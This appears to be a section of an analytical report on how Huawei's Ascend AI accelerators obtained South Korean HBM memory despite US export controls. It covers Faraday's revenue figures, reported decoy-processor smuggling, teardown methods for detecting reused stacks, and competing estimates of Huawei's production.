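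SemiAnalysis considered the shipments technically allowed, because the rule judges memory joined to a processor by the processor's performance. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* points out that this test applies only if processing is the package's dominant function, which would be hard to argue if the buyer wants only the memory. Even if the HBM rule allowed the shipments, a company that knew the memory was going to Huawei would still have needed a licence.

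SemiAnalysis's published evidence is mainly financial. Patel and colleagues reproduced a chart of CoAsia's revenue and wrote that it was "no coincidence" that sales had "exploded" just after the controls took effect. But a distributor's total revenue does not show which parts it sold or who received them.

Faraday's accounts are more informative. The figures below, in millions of Taiwan dollars, come from Quartr's *Faraday Technology (3035) Q1 2025 earnings summary* (2025) and *Faraday Technology (3035) Q2 2025 earnings summary* (2025), and from Faraday Technology's *Faraday Reports Third Quarter 2025 Results* (2025). The revenue figures in the first row are calculated from the growth rates Quartr gives for the next quarter.

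| Quarter | Total revenue | Revenue from mass production | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | about 2,950 | about 2,180 | 42.8% |
| January–March 2025 | 7,438 | 6,581 | 20.3% |
| April–June 2025 | 4,512 | 3,811 | 24.2% |
| July–September 2025 | 3,236 | not listed | 33.2% |

Faraday's revenue rose two and a half times in the first quarter after the rule took effect. Gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of what a company sells, barely moved by comparison:

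- increase in revenue ≈ 4,490 million
- increase in gross profit ≈ 240 million
- gross margin on the additional revenue ≈ 240 ÷ 4,490 ≈ 5 percent

Faraday's margin was normally above 40 percent, but it was about 5 percent on the new business. This suggests that Faraday was buying something expensive and passing most of the cost on to its customers, which would be consistent with HBM and with SemiAnalysis's description of the trade.

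Ordinary AI projects could look much the same, though. A customer that wants a finished accelerator may have Faraday buy the memory and arrange the packaging, and Faraday launched a new packaging service that quarter. In April 2024, long before the rule existed, the Taipei Times (2024) also reported that Faraday had secured its first AI project at the end of 2023 and expected business to pick up further in 2025 as more AI chips entered mass production.

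That forecast explains some of the increase, but probably not all of it. Faraday expected AI to contribute a high single-digit percentage of its revenue in 2024. In the first quarter of 2025, AI and high-performance computing accounted for 78 percent of its mass-production revenue, or about 69 percent of all revenue. The two categories may not be identical, but the jump is much larger than the forecast suggested. The accounts do not name the customers, so the jump could have come from one large legitimate customer or from the trade that SemiAnalysis described.

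The same accounts give an upper limit on how much memory could have moved this way. Faraday's mass-production revenue from AI and high-performance computing was about NT$5.1 billion (roughly $156 million) in the first quarter. If all of it had been spent on HBM, it would have bought about a million stacks at $150 each, or 1.6 million at $100. Some of the money must have gone on the processors and packaging, so the real number would be lower. Even at its height, the trade would probably have added less than a tenth to the 13 million stacks that SemiAnalysis thinks China had already obtained.

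Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei, according to TechRadar. The denial of ties does not settle the matter, because SemiAnalysis said that Faraday shipped to China, not that it dealt with Huawei itself. Faraday's president, Steve Wang, also told the Taipei Times, "It is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering." This objection is more serious, because the alleged trade would have had no purpose if nobody could remove the memory intact. TechRadar's account does not include a reply from CoAsia.

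By September 2025 Patel and colleagues believed that the trade had stopped, because Faraday's revenue had returned to normal. They credited their own disclosures, made privately in late January and publicly in April. Faraday's revenue did fall by 39 percent in the second quarter and 28 percent in the third, to about 10 percent above its level before the jump. The timing fits the public disclosure better than the private one, since the peak quarter included February and March. But revenue would also have fallen if Faraday had finished a large order.

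Other descriptions of the trade add less support than their number suggests, because ChinaTalk quoted the passage from SemiAnalysis, and AI Frontiers' later mention of several Taiwanese companies may draw partly on the same research. CoAsia could strengthen or weaken the case by publishing figures for its sales to Faraday. If SemiAnalysis is right, those sales should have risen shortly before Faraday's shipments did, and by a slightly smaller amount.

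Trade statistics are too coarse to show how the memory reached Huawei, because they sort goods by product category and destination, not by the company that eventually uses them. Sherri Wang (2026) reported in *South Korean chip exports increasingly flow to Taiwan for TSMC packaging* that demand for AI chips was sending a larger share of South Korea's semiconductor exports to Taiwan, where TSMC leads the packaging of Korean HBM with processors. A rise in those exports is therefore not enough to show that memory was going to Faraday, and a few hundred thousand diverted stacks could easily go unnoticed among them. Exporters can also declare memory packaged with a processor as a processor, so it may not appear in the memory figures at all.

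### The Information's report of November 2026

A similar trade reportedly supplied newer memory a year after SemiAnalysis thought the Faraday trade had ended. The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* describes a technique that was spreading among smugglers. According to Stan's summary in *HBM smuggling* (2026), one smuggler runs a firm that designs processors too weak for any data centre to want. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia join these processors to Samsung and SK Hynix memory. The packages travel through Hong Kong to mainland China, where workshops recover the memory and throw the processors away.

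The memory in this account is HBM3E, two generations newer than the HBM2E in the 910C samples. TechRadar adds that most of the HBM3E goes to Huawei's customers.

The Information also reported that Huawei had told some customers its next flagship accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, would use mostly Samsung and SK Hynix memory. According to the report, Chinese manufacturers could not make enough HBM, and Huawei had asked some customers to find their own supply. If that is right, Huawei is still short of Chinese memory more than a year after TechInsights found Korean HBM stacks in the 910C. Memory that customers supplied would also be harder to trace, since Huawei's purchasing records might not include it.

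Both memory makers told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix repeated that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. Like their replies about the 910C, these statements are compatible with the smuggling account, because in that account the makers sell the memory to a chip design firm and it reaches China after the sale.

The Information spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and other people familiar with the supply chain, a broader set of sources than a single leak. Smugglers would know how their own business works, but they also have reasons to exaggerate its success. TechRadar noted that the report relied heavily on anonymous dealers and gave no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. The Information said the trade's full extent was unclear. South Korean articles such as *"삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장* (한, 2026) and *“韓 HBM 없으면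 中 AI칩 못 만든다”…밀수업자들 기상천외한 수법까지* (서, 2026) follow the same report, so they should not count as separate confirmation.

A seizure or court case would help a great deal in showing how the memory reached Huawei, because officials can compel companies to hand over orders, customs declarations and payment records. For the logic dies, TSMC's order records and the US government's listing of Sophgo provided evidence beyond anonymous reports. The published accounts of memory smuggling contain no comparable evidence.

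The only hard number in the coverage comes from a Shenzhen broker, who told The Information that an HBM3E stack now cost about $4,000 in China, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, an accelerator with eight stacks would need about $32,000 of memory. Such a steep rise suggests that smugglers are bringing in far less memory than Chinese buyers want. If they could move millions of stacks cheaply, competition between them should have held the price down. But this is only one broker's figure, and memory has become scarcer outside China too.

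The report can't directly explain the 910C samples, because they contained an older generation of memory and TechInsights had the first of them by August 2025. But it is relevant to Steve Wang's claim that nobody can recover HBM from a package. If the workshops exist as described, recovery is possible, at least from packages designed for it. SemiAnalysis suspected that Faraday's packages used weak solder to make removal easier. According to TechRadar, the Seoul Economic Daily reported that many stacks warp or crack during recovery.

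### Whether a teardown could detect reused memory

Memory that has already been in one package may show signs of it. Inspectors looking for recycled chips check for leftover solder, scratches, cracks and separated layers. They may also run electrical tests, since transistors tend to slow down slightly with use.

The electrical tests would probably miss this kind of reuse. They work on chips taken from old equipment after years of use, but the memory attached to a decoy processor has hardly ever been switched on, so it should perform like new.

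Physical examination is more promising. A stack connects to the rest of its package through thousands of tiny solder bumps on the underside of the base die, and removing it is likely to disturb them. A lab could look for several things:

- **Foreign solder.** Low-temperature solders often contain bismuth or indium. If Faraday's packages used such a solder, as SemiAnalysis suspected, traces of those metals might remain on the bumps.
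- **Residue from the first package.** Packaging companies often fill the space under a stack with a resin. Fragments of a different resin from the one in the Ascend would be hard to explain in a new stack.
- **Extra heating.** Solder and copper react where they meet, and the layer of compound between them thickens with heat. But ordinary packaging also heats the stack, so the lab would need to compare it with one that had been through the normal process only once.
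- **Cracks or separated layers.** Sound waves can reveal gaps inside a package without opening it, and a cross-section can confirm them.

Labs could do much of this as part of their existing work, such as TechInsights' analysis of the Micron stack in Nvidia's B300. They would mainly need to include the joints beneath the base die and test enough of them, because a single cut passes through only a small share of the bumps and could miss a trace a fraction of a millimetre away.

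Damage is of limited use as a sign of removal. If removal ruins many stacks, Huawei or its customers would discard those that failed testing. The accelerators that reach a lab would then contain the surviving stacks, which are the most likely to look normal.

For that reason, finding no signs of reuse would make reuse less likely but wouldn't rule it out. Suppose a lab could detect 80 percent of reused stacks and never mistook a new one for a reused one. If 10 percent of the stacks in Huawei's accelerators were reused, finding no signs of reuse in a stack would lower the probability that it was reused from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If the lab could detect only 30 percent, the probability would fall only to about 7 percent. Nobody has published a detection rate for HBM, so the 80 and 30 percent rates are illustrative.

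A clear trace would be much more informative, because it would show that the stack had been in another package before the Ascend. It would not show which company made that package. It also would not prove that the memory entered China after the HBM rule, since someone could have salvaged it from other equipment before then.

TechInsights' public statement on the 910C, as Bloomberg reported it, did not mention reused stacks, but it was too short for the omission to mean much. TechInsights' subscribers may have images of the joints that would help show whether the stacks were reused.

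A teardown of the 960DT would test the recent smuggling reports better than another teardown of the 910C. HBM3E did not exist in 2020, so Korean HBM3E in a Huawei accelerator would rule out old stock that Huawei bought directly, even without a date code. A manufacturing date in 2025 or 2026 would also rule out memory that entered China before the HBM rule.

If investigators obtained one of the decoy packages, they could compare the lot numbers of its memory with those in a 960DT. One match would be only suggestive, because a maker can sell stacks from the same lot to several customers. Repeated matches, together with foreign solder on the accelerator's stacks, would link Huawei's memory to that trade without any help from Samsung or SK Hynix.

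## How analysts use the teardowns to estimate Huawei's supply

Analysts also use the teardown results to estimate how many accelerators Huawei can build. Two research firms, SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI, have published detailed models, and both treat HBM as the part Huawei is shortest of. Chinese companies made very little of it before 2026, so the answer depends mainly on how much foreign memory Huawei had and how fast it used it up. For the 910C, the calculation comes down to:

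number of 910Cs = stacks available to Huawei × share that end up in working chips ÷ 8

The teardown confirmed that HBM2E from both Korean makers works in a 910C, and Epoch AI relied on that to decide which chips could use Huawei's leftover 16-gigabyte HBM2E stacks in 2026. Huawei's newer 950DT has room for only four stacks, and even its smaller version needs each to hold 24 gigabytes and run at about 1,000 gigabytes a second. The leftover stacks are too small and too slow for that, so Epoch AI assigned them to more 910Cs.

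The teardown cannot show how many stacks of memory Huawei bought, because TechInsights would have found the same memory in its samples whether the total was one million or ten million.

### SemiAnalysis's model for 2024 and 2025

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs. They expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs.

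The analysts thought a shortage of HBM, rather than logic dies, was limiting Huawei's output. Huawei had its stock of TSMC dies, and they expected SMIC to make enough in 2025 for another million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. With enough HBM, they thought, Huawei's 2025 output could have reached 1.175 million.

They also expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, leaving Huawei dependent on CXMT. They expected CXMT to supply about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

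Other estimates for 2025 were much lower. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), cites a US Commerce Department figure of 200,000 AI chips for the whole of China. It also cites people familiar with Huawei's plans, who expected 300,000 to 400,000. It attributes a third estimate, of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, to SemiAnalysis. That appears to be a mistake, because Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis gave a figure of 805,000 for 2025 and forecast 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026.

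The low estimates are hard to reconcile with a large stockpile. Even 400,000 910Cs would have used only 3.2 million stacks, so if Huawei had most of the 13 million that SemiAnalysis thinks China obtained, it would have started 2026 with millions left. But by the autumn of 2026, memory was so scarce that Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers had raised prices by 20 to 50 percent, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Either Huawei made many more chips than the Commerce Department thought, or it had much less memory than SemiAnalysis thought.

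### Whether the stockpile should have run out

SemiAnalysis's own production figures don't obviously use up 13 million stacks. If every Ascend shipped in 2024 was a 910B with four stacks, and every 2025 unit that wasn't a 910C was also a 910B, the total is:

- 2024: 507,000 × 4 ≈ 2.0 million stacks
- 2025: (152,000 × 4) + (653,000 × 8) ≈ 5.8 million stacks
- both years ≈ 7.9 million stacks
- remaining from 13 million ≈ 5.1 million stacks, enough for about 640,000 more 910Cs

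That remainder contradicts the forecast that foreign HBM would run out by the end of 2025. It also contradicts the claim that a memory shortage limited production that year, because the extra 370,000 chips would have needed at most 3 million stacks.

Changing the mix of models does not close the gap. Huawei would have used about a million more memory stacks if nearly half of the 2024 units were 910Cs, and fewer if many of the 910Bs were the 910B4 version, which has only two stacks.

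Other buyers and manufacturing losses could close it. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of China's 13 million stacks went to Huawei. It also assumes that 80 percent of packages work, and when a package fails, the memory inside is usually lost along with the logic dies. Together, these assumptions mean that 64 percent of the stacks ended up in working Ascends:

- 13 million × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 8.3 million stacks in working chips
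- 8.3 million − 7.9 million ≈ 0.46 million left
- 0.46 million ÷ 8 ≈ 57,000 more 910Cs

At the 2025 rate, Huawei would build that many in about five weeks. SemiAnalysis's forecast is therefore plausible, provided close to 40 percent of the memory went to other companies or into packages that failed.

Neither 80 percent figure was measured. Lowering either by five percentage points would cut the total by about 65,000 910Cs, which is more than the remainder.

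### Epoch AI's model for 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. It builds the total from separate supplies of memory.

| Accelerator | Units in 2026 | Memory in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese DRAM, not HBM |
| 910C | 430,000 | Leftover foreign HBM2E |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller maker XMC |
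| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI points out that its total agrees with a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because half of Epoch AI's total, the 750,000 950PRs, also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

The 430,000 910Cs have two parts. Epoch AI attributes 280,000 to stacks left over at the end of 2025, and its notes give enough detail to reproduce the figure:

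- 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks for Huawei
- (300,000 910Bs × 4) + (610,000 910Cs × 8) ≈ 6.1 million stacks in finished chips
- 6.1 million ÷ 0.8 ≈ 7.6 million stacks used, including losses
- 10.4 million − 7.6 million = 2.8 million stacks left
- 2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000 910Cs

The arithmetic is correct, but the result is about five times the 57,000 you get by applying the same assumptions to SemiAnalysis's production figures. Most of the difference comes from 2024. Epoch AI subtracts memory for 910,000 chips made in "late-2024 and 2025". It estimates that 800,000 chips were made in 2025, which leaves only about 110,000 for 2024. SemiAnalysis's figure for the whole of 2024 is 507,000.

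Which count is right depends on when the 13 million stacks arrived. Epoch AI writes that Huawei accumulated them in the last few months of 2024, which would mean that chips finished earlier that year used other memory. But in SemiAnalysis, Patel and colleagues present 13 million as the total China had procured. If so, all the earlier chips, including 910Bs from 2022 and 2023, used stacks from that total, and little or nothing would have been left for 2026. Epoch AI took the number from SemiAnalysis, so it should probably have used SemiAnalysis's definition too. A reliable count of the 910Cs that Huawei shipped in 2026 would help settle the question.

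The evidence for the other 150,000 910Cs is weaker. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei put smuggled memory into some of its 2025 chips, which saved part of the stockpile for 2026. It estimated the amount of smuggled memory from the unusual rise in revenue at CoAsia and Faraday, the two Taiwanese companies in SemiAnalysis's account of the decoy-processor trade, assuming a price of $15 a gigabyte.

At that price, the memory in 150,000 910Cs would cost $288 million, or $450 million after allowing for failed packages and the share that went to other buyers. Faraday's revenue in the first half of 2025 exceeded its late-2024 level by less than $190 million in total, so much of the estimate must come from CoAsia. But CoAsia reportedly supplied Faraday, so adding the two companies' increases would count the same stacks twice. Epoch AI does not explain in its notes how it avoided this.

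Epoch AI also assumes that the smuggled memory was HBM3 or HBM3E. The 910C samples contained HBM2E, which connects to the processor differently, so Huawei could not simply have used HBM3 or HBM3E in its place. The estimate makes more sense if the smuggled memory was HBM2E, as SemiAnalysis reported. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures "highly speculative" and treats them as a scenario.

### The memory in the Ascend 950PR

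Half the accelerators in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate use memory that no outside lab appears to have publicly identified. As of early December 2026, no lab seems to have published a teardown of either version of the Ascend 950.

Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own HBM. Its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, announced in September 2025 that the chip would ship early the next year with in-house HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap*. Huawei later named the memory HiBL 1.0. Tom's Hardware and the Chinese press report cited by TrendForce also call it HBM, the former in an article on the Atlas 350, a card with 112 gigabytes of the memory. These accounts probably all rely on Huawei's own description.

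Besides the purported photograph and the low bandwidth that led Epoch AI to suspect something closer to LPDDR, the chip's capacity offers a clue. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes a second. Two arrangements of HBM would give those totals:

- eight stacks of 16 gigabytes, each running at 200 gigabytes a second
- four stacks of 32 gigabytes, each running at 400 gigabytes a second

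The first would have less bandwidth per stack than HBM2, which reached 307 gigabytes a second, and the second would need stacks with twice the capacity of those in the 910C. Neither looks like a standard product, whereas LPDDR commonly offers high capacity with modest bandwidth.

Even so, Epoch AI considers it possible that CXMT designed a custom, hybrid form of HBM for Huawei. The chip's purpose doesn't show which type of memory it uses either. Huawei built the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a language model processes a user's prompt. Prefill needs many calculations for each byte of memory read, so slow memory of any kind hurts performance less there than when the model writes its answer.

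A teardown could probably show quickly whether the memory is HBM and who made its dies. Huawei's description of the memory as "in-house" doesn't establish either, since Huawei could have designed the memory module and bought the dies from someone else. In late November 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) described Huawei as still shipping its own HBM "without a named source".

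CXMT is the most likely source of the dies, since it makes large amounts of LPDDR. But if they turned out to be Korean, the share of Huawei's 2026 accelerators with foreign memory would rise from about a third in Epoch AI's model to more than four-fifths.

Huawei also plans to present a more advanced HBM design at a conference in San Francisco in February 2027, with twice the density of data connections in Samsung's and SK Hynix's current products. It is unclear how close the design is to commercial production, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). A conference paper on a future design also does not show who made the memory in the 950PR.

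### How much HBM China was making

The estimate of 240,000 950DTs with Chinese memory is easier to check, because several publications followed CXMT's progress during 2026. Epoch AI bases its estimate on SemiAnalysis's figures for the number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that only about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers a month went to HBM at the end of 2025, and forecasts that the number would approach 30,000 by the end of 2026.

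Epoch AI assumed that CXMT would reach the higher rate of 30,000 only at the end of the year, and it applied its five-month lag from wafer to finished accelerator. Those two choices cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been.

CXMT had little commercial reason to expand HBM production quickly. Rising prices for ordinary DRAM had lifted its operating margin to about 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and Wang and colleagues write that ordinary memory had become more profitable than HBM. They expect CXMT to make more HBM anyway, partly because the Chinese government wants it for domestic AI chips.

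Even Epoch AI's cautious figure now looks too high for 2026. DIGITIMES reported in October 2025 that CXMT aimed to start mass-producing HBM3 in 2026, but in January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) described Chinese HBM as still in early verification. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* later reported that CXMT had originally planned a launch in the first half of the year but had placed no orders for mass production of HBM3.

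By the end of August, CXMT was making the newer HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in late October that only about 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E chips met specifications, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. At those rates, CXMT would have to make 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of good ones. One of the sources expected limited production to begin within two months.

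If production began in November or December and the memory took five months to reach finished Ascends, most of it would appear in chips completed in 2027. For Huawei to make 240,000 950DTs in 2026 with Chinese HBM, CXMT would have needed substantial earlier output that these reports do not mention, or Huawei would have needed another Chinese supplier. XMC is unlikely to have supplied enough, since Epoch AI assumes it makes only a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. In late November Downing reported that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume.

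Speed is another problem. The 950DT's advertised bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes a second, which requires about 1,000 from each of its four stacks. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in testing. The industry standard for HBM3 has a maximum of 819 gigabytes a second per stack. Four stacks at that speed would give the 950DT about 3,300, well short of 4,000.

CXMT may be improving faster than expected. According to an analysis reported by 장 (2026) in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*, it has started mass production of HBM3E, and the headline gives a yield of 40 percent. That would help Huawei in 2027 but could hardly change its 2026 output. Stan relays a report that Huawei has asked some 960DT customers to find their own memory, which is also consistent with the shortage.

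### What the findings say about export controls

Analysts cite the foreign parts in Huawei's accelerators as evidence for two seemingly opposite views. One is that export controls are working, because Huawei still needed chips from Taiwan and South Korea and ran short when supplies tightened. The other is that the controls leaked, because Huawei got the chips anyway.

McGuire argues for the first view by comparing Huawei's total computing output with Nvidia's. In his most generous case, Huawei makes 800,000 910Cs in 2025 and reaches about 5 percent of Nvidia's output. That figure falls to 2 percent in 2027, even though he assumes Huawei makes 4 million chips that year. He presents 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, but it is close to what SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI think Huawei made. His conclusion still holds because he also did the calculation for 800,000 chips.

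Because the Ascend 950 has less processing power than the 910C, McGuire also suggests that SMIC may be struggling to make advanced chips and that TSMC may have made most or all of the dies in the 910B and 910C. Epoch AI attributes the lower processing power to smaller logic dies. Huawei reduced each one from about 665 square millimetres to about 400, probably because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. This suggests that SMIC had trouble making large dies efficiently, but it could still have made some of the earlier ones.

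Patel and colleagues give the most detailed account of the leaks, including the TSMC dies and the Samsung memory that Chinese customers passed to Huawei, but they conclude that the controls have been effective in limiting Chinese chip production. Both findings can be true if Huawei made fewer chips than it could have with free access to memory, but more than it could have if no foreign memory had got through.

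Combining the three sources' figures gives a rough idea of both effects. The table shows Huawei's computing output as a percentage of Nvidia's.

| Memory available to Huawei | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No foreign memory | close to 0 | about 2 |
| Estimated actual supply | about 5 | about 4 |
| Enough for all available logic dies | about 7 | about 18 |

The top row assumes that Huawei had almost no HBM of its own in 2025. For 2026, it excludes the 510,000 accelerators that have foreign memory in Epoch AI's model. Those are a third of the units but about 44 percent of the computing power, because a 910C does more calculations per second than a 950.

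The bottom row is based on SemiAnalysis's estimates of what Huawei could have built with enough memory: 1.175 million Ascends in 2025 and more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. The 2026 estimate assumes that SMIC's advanced production lines could be switched to making Ascend dies, so 18 percent is probably near the upper limit. The figures all leave out ways Huawei might have adapted, such as making more chips with slower memory.

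Both views are right, but their relative importance changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 foreign memory let Huawei make most of the chips it could have made without a shortage. By 2026 the stockpile was much smaller relative to the number of logic dies SMIC could make, and the HBM shortage reduced Huawei's output by far more than the remaining leaks added to it.

The word "leak" also covers both legal and illegal shipments. As CSIS noted, before December 2024 the export rules did not cover HBM shipments to China as a whole, so much of the stockpile could have entered the country legally, and only a new rule could stop those shipments. Unlicensed transfers to Huawei, and later shipments that broke the new rule, were enforcement problems.

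Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* describes the Korean memory as smuggled, as if the teardown had confirmed this, but TechInsights publicly identified only who made the memory.

The findings also matter for US sales of AI chips to China. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow exports of Nvidia's H200, partly, McGuire writes, out of concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. In the case of the 910C, the teardown weakens that argument, because Huawei's 2025 sales depended on a stock of foreign dies and memory and so were a poor guide to how many accelerators China could make by itself.

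The harder disagreement is over how long Huawei will need foreign memory. Patel and colleagues think CXMT could eventually make tens of millions of stacks a year, and they want tighter controls on the equipment it needs and on the Chinese packaging companies that could help it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's domestic supply in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from 2.7 to 9 times Huawei's. Huawei could therefore stop depending on Korean HBM and still produce only about a hundredth of Nvidia's computing power in 2028.
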